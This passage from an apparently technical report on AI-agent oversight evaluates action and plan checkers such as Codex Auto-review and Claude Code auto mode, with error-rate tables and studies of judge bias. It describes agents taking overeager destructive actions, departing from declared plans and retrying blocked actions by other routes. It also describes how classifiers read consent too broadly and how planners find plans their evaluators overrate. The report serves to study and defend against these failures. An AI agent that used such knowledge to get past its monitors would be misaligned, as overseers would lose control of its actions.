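None of the companies has described special training for these evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic give general models a written policy, and Google has published too little to tell. A name change in Codex's code is weak evidence of specialization. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a commentator's article from April, pointed out that the code had replaced the reviewer's model name, "gpt-5.4", with "codex-auto-review", and took this as a sign of specialization. But two weeks after the article, Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4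 Thinking. OpenAI trained a dedicated reviewer as part of two earlier Codex models, but that reviewer judges finished code.

In Chrome, the critic can veto an action and send feedback to the planner, which then tries another approach. If the planner fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user. A mistaken veto therefore usually leads to one more attempt, which keeps B small and justifies a strict critic.

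Chrome also asks the user in some cases regardless of the critic's verdict. Parker explains that the browser checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and requires confirmation before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password. In the decision rule, this amounts to setting H so high that no plausible q is low enough to skip the question. These requirements don't depend on a model's estimate of q, so they still work when that estimate is wrong.

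Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) says that Jules's critic reviews and refines a plan before the agent writes any code. Google's reported 9.5% reduction in task failures is the only published result for a deployed check of whole plans, but it is hard to interpret because Google gives neither the original failure rate nor the method of comparison. If the reduction is relative, as the wording suggests, a failure rate of 20% would fall to 18.1%. Because the critic also improves the plan, some of the benefit may come from a second draft rather than from the ability to tell good plans from bad ones. The figure also covers failed coding tasks, which are different from plans that work but aren't what the user wanted.

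### How rarely Auto-review stops an agent

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It can act freely within those limits. When it needs to go beyond them, Auto-review decides whether to allow it, instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

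On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It denied the other 0.9%, but these denials may not all be false positives, because users sometimes approve bad actions.

The reviewer's accuracy matters only for the actions it receives. If the shared drive is in the folders where Codex may write, the agent can delete the old files without review. OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox when too many routine requests reach the reviewer. This saves time, but it lets more actions go unreviewed.

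### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode also starts with fixed rules, which let the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without calling the classifier. The classifier checks most other actions.

The classifier works in two stages, which use the same model and the same input. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model reviews the action again and reasons in writing before it gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the system seldom needs the written reasoning.

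Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together.

| Test set of single actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | Blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one flagged, so it can reduce mistaken blocks but can't catch actions that the first stage missed. These figures imply that it releases about 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

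The decision rule shows when that trade is worthwhile. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the second stage prevents about 80,900 mistaken blocks and lets through 104 more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile as long as one dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken block. With H = 99 and B = 1, the ratio is only 99, so the second stage is clearly worth using. But a mistaken block often means only a retry, and losing the sole copy of the records for an audit could easily be worse than 780 retries. The first stage alone might therefore be better for irreversible deletions.

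The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which auto mode missed about 9. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

### Most blocks hit harmless actions

Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% matters, because harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The next table shows the results of applying both stages to a million actions, again assuming that 1 in 1,000 is dangerous.

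| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| All | 4,826 | 995,174 | 1,000,000 |

Only 830 of the 4,826 blocks, or about 17%, stop a dangerous action. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.) With the first stage alone, the share would be about 1%. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the share with both stages would be 68%, so judging a block requires some idea of how often the agent misbehaves.

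This makes it risky to read denials as evidence that a check is working. Anthropic cites denials in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But a session may contain hundreds of actions. If 25 of them reach the classifier and all are harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions.

### Consent read too broadly

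When the classifier wrongly allows an action, it has usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission for the force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

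For an action like a force-push, q depends mostly on whether the user agreed to it. Suppose the classifier assigns a 100% probability that an unauthorized force-push would be bad. If it estimates a 99.5% chance that the user consented, q is 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the action is allowed. If the true chance of consent is 60%, q should have been 40%. Better detection of destructive commands would not correct this error.

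Anthropic's documentation now describes a stricter standard. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push will overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action. The user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. It rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code compacts the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

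On the shared drive, "don't delete anything until the audit is over" would count as a limit. "The auditors are looking at old records" states a fact, so the classifier would have to infer what it means for the deletion.

Auto mode can make far more errors on vague requests than Anthropic has reported. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests that were clear about the goal but not about which targets the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

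Part of this came from coverage, because the classifier does not evaluate edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When agents lacked the usual command for a clean-up task, they often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files. But even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

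Ji and colleagues chose these requests because they were ambiguous, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also tested an early version, before Anthropic changed the model and many of the rules. Still, both error rates were high, which suggests that moving the threshold would not have helped much. Asking the user is often the best decision for requests like these.

### After a denial

A blocked agent still has to finish its task, so each system tries to steer it towards a safer method without letting it retry forever.

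| System | What the agent receives | When it has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Feedback for a new attempt | After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user |
| Codex | The reviewer's reasons, and an order not to seek the same outcome by another route | After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
| Claude Code | The reason for the block, often just the name of the rule | After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions |

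The limits matter because every attempt is another chance for a mistaken approval. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same bad action will get at least one through 43% of the time. The figure is probably lower when the attempts are similar, because the classifier tends to classify them the same way. An agent that tries a very different route to the same outcome has a better chance of approval than one that repeats similar attempts.

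The user can also override a denial. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can tell the agent to retry one. When no user was present to do this, Claude Code at first ended the run after too many blocks. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task.

### How auto mode changed during 2026

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By November 12, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. When no user is present, runs start in manual mode unless someone changes the setting.

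The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic's servers can run the check as part of the agent's requests. If they return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

The written policy in Anthropic's settings now separates actions by whether the user's consent can permit them. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user has said in the conversation, and the built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders. A "soft deny" rule blocks destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user specifically asks for them. Hard rules protect against the classifier's tendency to read consent too broadly, because the classifier no longer has to judge consent for those actions. They also block the action in the rare case when the user does want it, and the user must then run it by hand or leave auto mode.

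Anthropic reports better results since launch. In tests with outside attackers, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set of 720 attempted prompt injections, none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned that comparison, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the classifier can account for little of Claude's resistance.

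Evidence from real work is more relevant to overeager actions. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Different flagging rates could also distort the comparison. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much harm the classifier prevented.

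Auto mode nudges Claude to continue without stopping for clarification, unless the user's prompt or stored instructions call for it. This saves users time on routine work, but it removes the best option for many plans with a moderate q, which is to ask the user.

The default rules partly make up for this. They block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so if the classifier applied them correctly, it would stop the shared-drive deletion for both users. Each could then clear the block by naming the files and the deletion. For the user without an audit, this works much like a question and adds one interruption. The user with an audit gets the same chance to reconsider but no reminder of the audit, and someone who has forgotten it may simply approve.

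## When the evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge

An evaluator that never received the message about an audit can approve a disastrous deletion, just as a user who has forgotten the audit can. An evaluator can lack the knowledge it needs in five ways: its input may omit the deciding fact, the plan may leave open what the agent will do, the agent may not follow the plan, the case may be unlike anything in the training data, or the consequences may be too hard to foresee.

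### The deciding fact is missing

Suppose the user mentioned the audit only in a phone call. The evaluator then has no message about the audit, so it receives the same input as it does for the second user, who has no audit. Because a trained evaluator's judgment depends only on its input, it has to treat the two deletions alike.

Training can then only find the best single score. Take 1,000 users with this same visible context, and suppose that someone still needs the old files in 20 of the cases. As before, users accept the deletion with probability 0.02 if someone needs the files and 0.95 if nobody does. The share who accept is

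m = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93.

If the evaluator gives all of them the score e, its average cross-entropy loss is

L(e) = −m log e − (1 − m) log(1 − e).

The slope of L is −m/e + (1 − m)/(1 − e), which is zero only when e = m. More training examples bring the score closer to 0.93 but never separate the 20 deletions that destroy files someone needs from the rest. Although the score is perfectly calibrated, any threshold either blocks all 1,000 deletions or allows all 20 harmful ones.

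The people who supply the labels may also lack the relevant fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses reward learning from people who see only part of an agent's behaviour. Even if the learning system knows exactly what they can see, their feedback determines the true objective only up to a constant and a set of alternatives that would have produced identical feedback. Some settings have no such alternatives, but in others an agent that perfectly pursued one would do badly by the true objective, and more feedback of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

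The best measurements of how often missing facts matter come from chat answers, not plans. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), a model judge rated the same health and finance answers with and without seeing a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the average safety rating from about 5 to about 3 out of 7. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap, even when professionals had ranked those facts as the most relevant.

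Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar effect in ChatGPT histories donated by users in four countries. They re-rated 5,657 health conversations in light of what each user had disclosed earlier. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk were re-rated as high-risk, and ratings of fitness advice changed most. A judge that reads about someone's illnesses may rate risk higher in general, and the study measured rated risk, not harm. But in the high-risk cases that the researchers examined, the deciding fact was usually in the user's history, so a better search could have found it.

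*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that an agent never looked up from facts it saw and ignored. For example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart still holds three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without opening the cart also buys those three. In 30 failed runs on everyday app tasks, the agent had not looked up the necessary information in 11 and had seen but ignored it in 10. In 30 failed household runs, the counts were 8 and 20.

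The proposed remedy is a check before every action that changes something. A second agent reviews the history, looks up missing facts with read-only calls, and approves or rejects the action. If it rejects the action, the first agent receives the conflicting evidence but not the second agent's opinion. The table shows the percentage of app tasks that GPT-5-mini completed.

| Set-up | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
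|---|---|---|
| No check | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| The agent criticizes its own proposed actions | 60.1 | 40.1 |
| Prompts to explore and to inspect contents | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| The same prompts plus the check | 78.0 | 62.6 |

Self-criticism without new facts made results worse. Most of the improvement came from telling the agent to look before acting. The separate check added 6.0 points on ordinary tasks and 2.2 on harder ones.

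If no lookup or question settles the matter, the evaluator needs a verdict other than yes or no. *AgentS4D* (2026) labels a finished run "Inconclusive" when it shows no sign of harm but the records aren't good enough to conclude that it was safe. A plan evaluator could use the same verdict to trigger a question, but only if it recognizes which fact is missing. For the shared drive, it would have to consider that somebody might be auditing the files.

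### The plan leaves too much open

Almost any user would accept a plan to "remove whatever nobody needs". An agent could carry it out by emptying caches, by deleting the old files or by deleting a colleague's folder. The plan stands for a set of possible runs, and approving it approves all of them:

E(c, p) = Σ P(run | c, p) × P(user accepts the results of that run | c).

The next table applies this to the user with the audit, using invented chances for each run.

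| What the agent ends up doing | Chance | Chance that the user accepts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties caches | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Deletes the old files | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Deletes a colleague's folder | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The correct score is about 0.71, but an evaluator that considers only the most likely run will give 0.98. Even 0.71 doesn't describe any of the three runs well.

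A precisely worded plan can have the same problem if its steps depend on what the agent finds, as the deletion of the old files does. A plan with ten independent yes-or-no conditions can unfold in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Soteria can verify every branch of such a plan, but only against written rules.

Vague plans also draw out few objections. In *AdaPlanBench*, which tests planners on whole plans for household tasks, a planner discovers a hidden constraint only by proposing a plan that violates it. For example, someone who wants the wrinkles out of a suit may be worried about tools that generate high heat. The planner would learn this by proposing to use an iron, but not by proposing to "remove the wrinkles". On tasks with about 20 constraints from the environment and 22 from the user, GPT-5 reached an acceptable plan 67.75% of the time, the best result of ten models.

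The planners also repeated an average of 0.50 violations of already disclosed user constraints per task, compared with 0.30 for constraints from the environment. An evaluator should therefore check each revised plan against every constraint disclosed so far.

It is best to split an open-ended plan where it starts to depend on unknown results. The evaluator can first approve listing the old files, then judge the deletion once the list exists. The second version of the plan should name the folders, limit how much the agent may delete, and specify when the agent must stop. Splitting the plan requires a second review. If the list has 40,000 files, a summary by folder and owner will help a human reviewer more than the list itself.

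### The agent does something else

A precise plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B followed their plans on simulated household tasks, two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs.

In the condition most like ordinary use, the model wrote a plan and then worked one step at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program matched the plan's steps to the model's actions. A run counted as following the plan if every step the program could score appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

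| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (web) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

Agents usually departed from their plans, especially from longer ones. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because some groups of long plans are small. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs also agreed only 71% of the time (κ = 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about as well. A departure isn't always a mistake, since an agent that finds the mug on a different counter should change its route. But the evaluator approved the original plan, and that approval may not apply to the new route.

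Oota and colleagues also built executors that restrict the agent to one of four approaches. The agent can follow a fixed plan, revise the rest of the plan after each step, or divide the task into subgoals and delegate them. In the fourth, called Search, the agent writes several plans and runs each in a fresh copy of the environment, and a model judge picks the best run.

A separate model judge scored the quality of each written plan from 0 to 3. It received only the goal, the available tools and the plan. Its instructions ruled out any use of the agent's actions, tool outputs, errors or final answer. The judge's position is close to that of a plan evaluator, except that the tasks involve no particular user. The table gives the household results for DeepSeek-V4 first and Qwen3.6-35B second.

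| Approach | Plan quality | Plan steps completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.75, 2.44 | 87%, 86% | 55%, 56% |
| Revision after each step | 2.84, 2.66 | 100%, 100% | 64%, 68% |
| Subgoals | 2.72, 2.82 | 81%, 79% | 85%, 74% |
| Search | 2.53, 1.94 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 79% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 2.84, 2.76 | not reported | 48%, 54% |

Search had the lowest quality scores for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B but completed the most tasks. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and its success was never stronger than 0.181, so the score explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. The correlation may be weak partly because most scores were near the top of the scale and so varied little.

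Completing more of the plan did not guarantee success either. The subgoal approach completed the smallest share of its steps but beat both the fixed plan and revision after each step. Its plans had 10 to 13 steps, compared with about 4 for revision after each step, so one missed step may have mattered less. An agent that keeps revising its plan can also complete every step of the current version even if it abandoned much of the original.

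These results are evidence against using a plan's apparent quality to predict whether it will work. They don't show that an evaluator would fail to notice when a particular user would reject a plan, because these tasks have a goal but no user with preferences or permissions.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21,120 finished runs by a coding agent. Periodically reminding the agent of its plan reduced violations and improved success. But a poor plan was worse than none, so an evaluator who mistakenly approves one does more harm when the agent is more obedient.

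Standing instructions have similar problems. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 written project instructions with the code changes that agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, but this figure combines instructions that agents always followed with instructions they never followed. A developer should therefore test compliance with each important instruction separately.

An agent can also depart from a plan by leaving something out. Suppose the approved plan is to copy the old files to an archive and then delete the originals. If the agent skips the copying, every action it takes is in the plan, but the records are lost. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) examines finished runs and finds that missing safety steps, not forbidden actions, caused most of the safety failures for both models it analysed. A check on the delete command has to confirm both that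 the plan allows deletion and that the archive exists.

The most reliable remedy is an executor that starts each step only after the earlier ones have succeeded. This makes the agent less flexible, because it has to come back for approval whenever it has a good reason to change the plan.

### The case is unlike the training data

The toy reward model from the discussion of training learned to penalize deletion during an audit. It has no feature for a lawsuit that requires the user to preserve records, so it gives deletion a score of 0.70 in that case, the same as for a user with no audit. A language model would probably recognize that a lawsuit resembles an audit, because its training text covers both. How far such knowledge carries over to new situations would need to be tested.

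Evaluators trained on chat judge agents poorly. *AgentDoG* found that general models clearly beat existing safety classifiers at judging finished trajectories. Most of those classifiers were trained on single prompts or short dialogues, and one of them, ShieldGemma, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, another classifier of harmful content, as a runtime check for tool-using agents. It flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections on another benchmark. Its false-positive rate was about the same in both tests (9% and 10%), so a developer who monitored only mistaken blocks would not have noticed the lower detection rate.

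Training on agents helps, but the gains shrink outside the training set. *StepGuard* reached 74.9% accuracy on six sources of risk after training on two others. In *SafeCoEvo* (2026), further training of a guard model raised its recall by 1.1 percentage points on one outside benchmark of agent runs and 2.8 on another. The model also became slightly worse at recognizing safe runs.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) has the most encouraging result. Its method uses 55 file-system tasks to teach an agent to resist attacks. On eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites, attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time, compared with overall rates of 41% to 63% for unmodified agents. But this defence is part of the agent, not a separate evaluator. Recognizing an attack may also carry over to other tools more easily than recognizing what a user would dislike.

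Evaluators can handle a new format more easily than a new subject. *UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard on matching versions of prompts, conversations and agent runs so that it can handle unfamiliar formats, but the paper explicitly makes no claim about entirely new tools, policies or areas of safety. None of these studies measured whether an evaluator still works with a new user's preferences.

A developer can test the evaluator on a sample of plans from the new setting before relying on it. Most of the effort goes into finding enough bad plans. If the evaluator catches all of 60 independently chosen bad plans, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of bad plans in that setting. Until then, the system should ask the user more often about unfamiliar kinds of plan.

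### The consequences are too hard to foresee

Plan evaluation is most promising if checking a plan is easier than making one. Checking is easier for some problems. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes a search, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A computer can check each line of a formal proof without any record of how someone found it. A test suite can check a program in a similar way, but only for the behaviour the tests cover. In all three cases, the checker has all the information it needs.

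An evaluator can't be sure of correctly judging a plan to free space on a shared drive, because the right verdict may depend on what an auditor requests three months later. The planner also has to find only one sequence of steps that frees the space, while the evaluator has to rule out every serious harm those steps might cause. Checking a plan can therefore be harder than making it, especially when the plan affects people over a long time.

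Even the immediate effects of single actions can be hard to predict. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), leading models tested on the WebGuard benchmark predicted the outcomes of actions on websites with less than 60% accuracy and caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Newer models may well do better, but a plan's later steps depend on the outcomes of earlier ones, so prediction errors accumulate. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short horizons.

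In December 2022, Paul Christiano debated a version of this problem with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. They were discussing plans that might disempower humanity, but the reasoning also applies when the stakes are smaller. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans only one day ahead. The planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes a bad plan, which the supervisor approves.

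Christiano asked how the planner could have acquired this ability without carrying out any plans that took years, and why whatever mechanism produced it wouldn't also improve the supervisor. Alfour replied that a planner trained by trial and error on ever more complex real tasks would pick up new heuristics from its environment. The training objective would do little to constrain these heuristics, so the planner's behaviour would become unpredictable.

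Christiano didn't think this explained why the supervisor would fall behind. In his proposal, the planner and the supervisor are parts of the same model and receive the same data. If the planner uses a tool, the supervisor also receives the result. Training corrects the supervisor if it is systematically wrong about which plans are risky. Alfour still worried that the planner and its tools could become a larger system that is hard to control. Christiano agreed in principle that a model with an external workspace can think in ways that the model alone cannot.

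Christiano's question is a strong challenge to the assumption that planners will inevitably become too capable for their evaluators to judge. But his answer requires the planner and evaluator to share what they know, and in many deployed systems they don't. For instance, Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the tool results that the agent relies on.

Sharing data also helps only with consequences that the data cover. Feedback about free disk space teaches a model to predict free disk space, not what an auditor will request. The supervisor may also fail to use the planner's implicit understanding of a consequence, a problem that Christiano said was the focus of his own research.

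When nobody can foresee the consequences, the best option is often to delay the irreversible part of the plan. The agent could move the old files to cheaper storage and delete them after a year. The user pays for the storage, but the evaluator no longer has to predict what the auditor will want.

### What each remedy costs

Four remedies apply to several of these failures.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
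|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | Facts and wishes that only the user knows | Anything the user has forgotten or can't foresee | The user's time and attention |
| A trial run in a copy | What the steps do to files and programs | Reactions of people outside the copy | Several runs, and an environment that the system can copy and reset |
| Approval tied to one version | That the plan or its targets have changed | Mistakes in the approved version | Repeated approvals |
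| A fresh check before each irreversible step | The current state and the exact command | Harm from later steps | Extra lookups, model calls and mistaken blocks |

Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision and costs less than the expected mistake.

Oota and colleagues' Search approach, which tried an average of 3.35 plans per task, is a good test of trial runs. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 completed 92% with Search, averaged over all runs, compared with 53% when the same judge chose among three runs without declared plans. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gain. Search also beat repeated runs on WebArena, but it was about one point worse on software repairs.

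A judge that sees the results can still choose wrongly. In 60% of the household tasks, at least one of the three runs without declared plans succeeded, so the judge passed over a successful run in about 7% of tasks. Copying the environment can also be impractical. A full copy of the shared drive would take 950 GB, and the user is already short of space. A dry run that only lists the affected files would take almost no space, but it wouldn't show which programs would break without those files.

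Approval tied to one version of a plan lapses when anything important changes. To detect changes, the system can store a short code computed from the plan and its list of files, and compare it with a new code before acting. But if each of 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of changing the plan's text, the original approval remains valid for the whole run only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. It is better to tie the approval to the irreversible steps and their targets, so that the agent can reorder harmless steps without asking again.

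The contents of the drive can change even if the plan does not. For instance, an auditor might add a file to an old folder after the evaluator approves deleting the folder. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this kind of flaw, in which an agent checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined remedies in *Mind the Gap* reduced the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

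A fresh check should come as late as possible. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) recommends checking for relevant changes immediately before execution, because a browsing agent's view of a page grows stale while the model decides what to do, which can take several seconds. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a suitable interface for checking single actions. Its guard receives the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it with a reason. The agent may revise a blocked action up to a fixed number of times.

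Frequent checks add calls. Jiang and colleagues' method raised the share of read-only calls from 70% to 83% on ordinary app tasks, and it needs extra model calls for every change. Mistaken blocks also accumulate, even at a false-positive rate as low as auto mode's. Limiting the checks to irreversible steps reduces both the extra calls and the mistaken blocks.

On the shared drive, the agent could list the old files and ask one question that names the folders. The system could then apply the user's approval only to the files on that list and check the list again just before deleting them. This adds one interruption and a few lookups. If the user has forgotten the audit and nobody wrote it down, the deletion will still pass every check, and only a backup can restore the records.

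## When the evaluator favours the planner or is optimized against

An evaluator that has every relevant fact can still approve a bad plan. It may lean towards approval or make the same mistakes as the planner. If the planner searches for plans that score well, it will also tend to find ones the evaluator overrates.

### Judges that approve too readily

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had a dozen models judge about 1,300 finished runs by agents that worked on websites and desktop programs. Scripts had already determined which runs succeeded. Every model's verdicts were too favourable overall, which they call agreement bias. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind. The judge approved the run even though the agent put the first search result in the cart without sorting by price and never checked out.

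Repeated verdicts on failed web runs were right only 48% of the time, so majority voting didn't help. The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and hiding the agent's prose from the judge did not remove it.

In the proposed remedy, the model first describes what a good run would involve, having seen only the task and the opening screen. It then reads the run and judges it with that description in view. The table gives the share of runs each model misjudged.

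| Judge | Failed runs approved, usual prompt | Failed runs approved, two steps | Successful runs rejected, usual prompt | Successful runs rejected, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Andrade and colleagues also had a judge supervise agents during their runs. A web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. On a two-part robot task, the rate of full success fell from 24% without a judge to 16% with the ordinary judge, which was lenient, and rose to 32% with the two-step judge.

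These experiments covered finished and partial runs, not plans, but the remedy would be easy to adapt. Before seeing the plan, the evaluator could read the user's request and messages and list what an acceptable plan must respect. If it has already written "keep whatever the auditors need", it may be less likely to justify the deletion. Evaluators can also be too strict. GPT-5 raised many false alarms in Huang and colleagues' test, so a developer has to measure the rates of both missed problems and false alarms with the prompt that the system will use.

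### A model judging its own work

Many agents check their own actions, often in the conversation where they proposed them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on single actions and code changes, varying only where the proposal appeared. Models rated the same proposal as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

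When a model rated code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model wrote and rated the code in a single response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mostly because it overrated faulty code. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when the code was presented as its own. Allowing more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

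Telling a model that it had written a proposal had little effect. The bias came from where the proposal appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written it. A test on a fixed set of other models' actions will therefore make self-checking look more reliable than it is. The obvious remedy is to give the evaluator each plan in a new conversation, which adds very little overhead.

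A model can still prefer work that resembles its own when it judges in a new conversation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for answer quality and finds that GPT and Claude judges also favour other models from their own families, though Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds a similar family preference among Qwen models that judge images and text.

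The main concern when checking plans is whether this familiarity makes an evaluator accept bad work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems with known answers. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a planner's plans are acceptable and the evaluator passes 95% of those. If it also passes half of the bad plans, 74% of the approved plans are acceptable (0.57 / (0.57 + 0.20)), a gain of 14 percentage points. If it passes 80% of the bad plans, the gain is only 4 points.

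Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, and the largest when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Self-checking may add little because newer reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem.

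### Mistakes that planner and evaluator share

Using an evaluator from another company helps, but its errors won't be independent of the planner's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because even forecasters who know the true odds will all be wrong when the less likely outcome occurs. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) find that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

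*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates two causes of shared errors, using tasks in which models have to infer what their teammates are thinking. Most of the errors came from cases that were hard for every model, and the rest were specific to copies of the same model. Mixing different models removes only the second kind. In the shared-drive example, a planner might miss the audit because the user mentioned it in passing, and an evaluator model from another company could easily miss it for the same reason.

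A standard test set can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of a planner's plans are bad and the evaluator misses 10% of the bad plans in the test set. The developer would expect 1% of all plans to be both bad and approved. But if the evaluator misses 60% of the bad plans this planner writes, the true figure is 6%. The test set therefore needs bad plans that the planner wrote while trying to write good ones, as well as good plans with inserted faults.

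### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Suppose the planner writes 100 plans and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Let the score be

S = V + ε,

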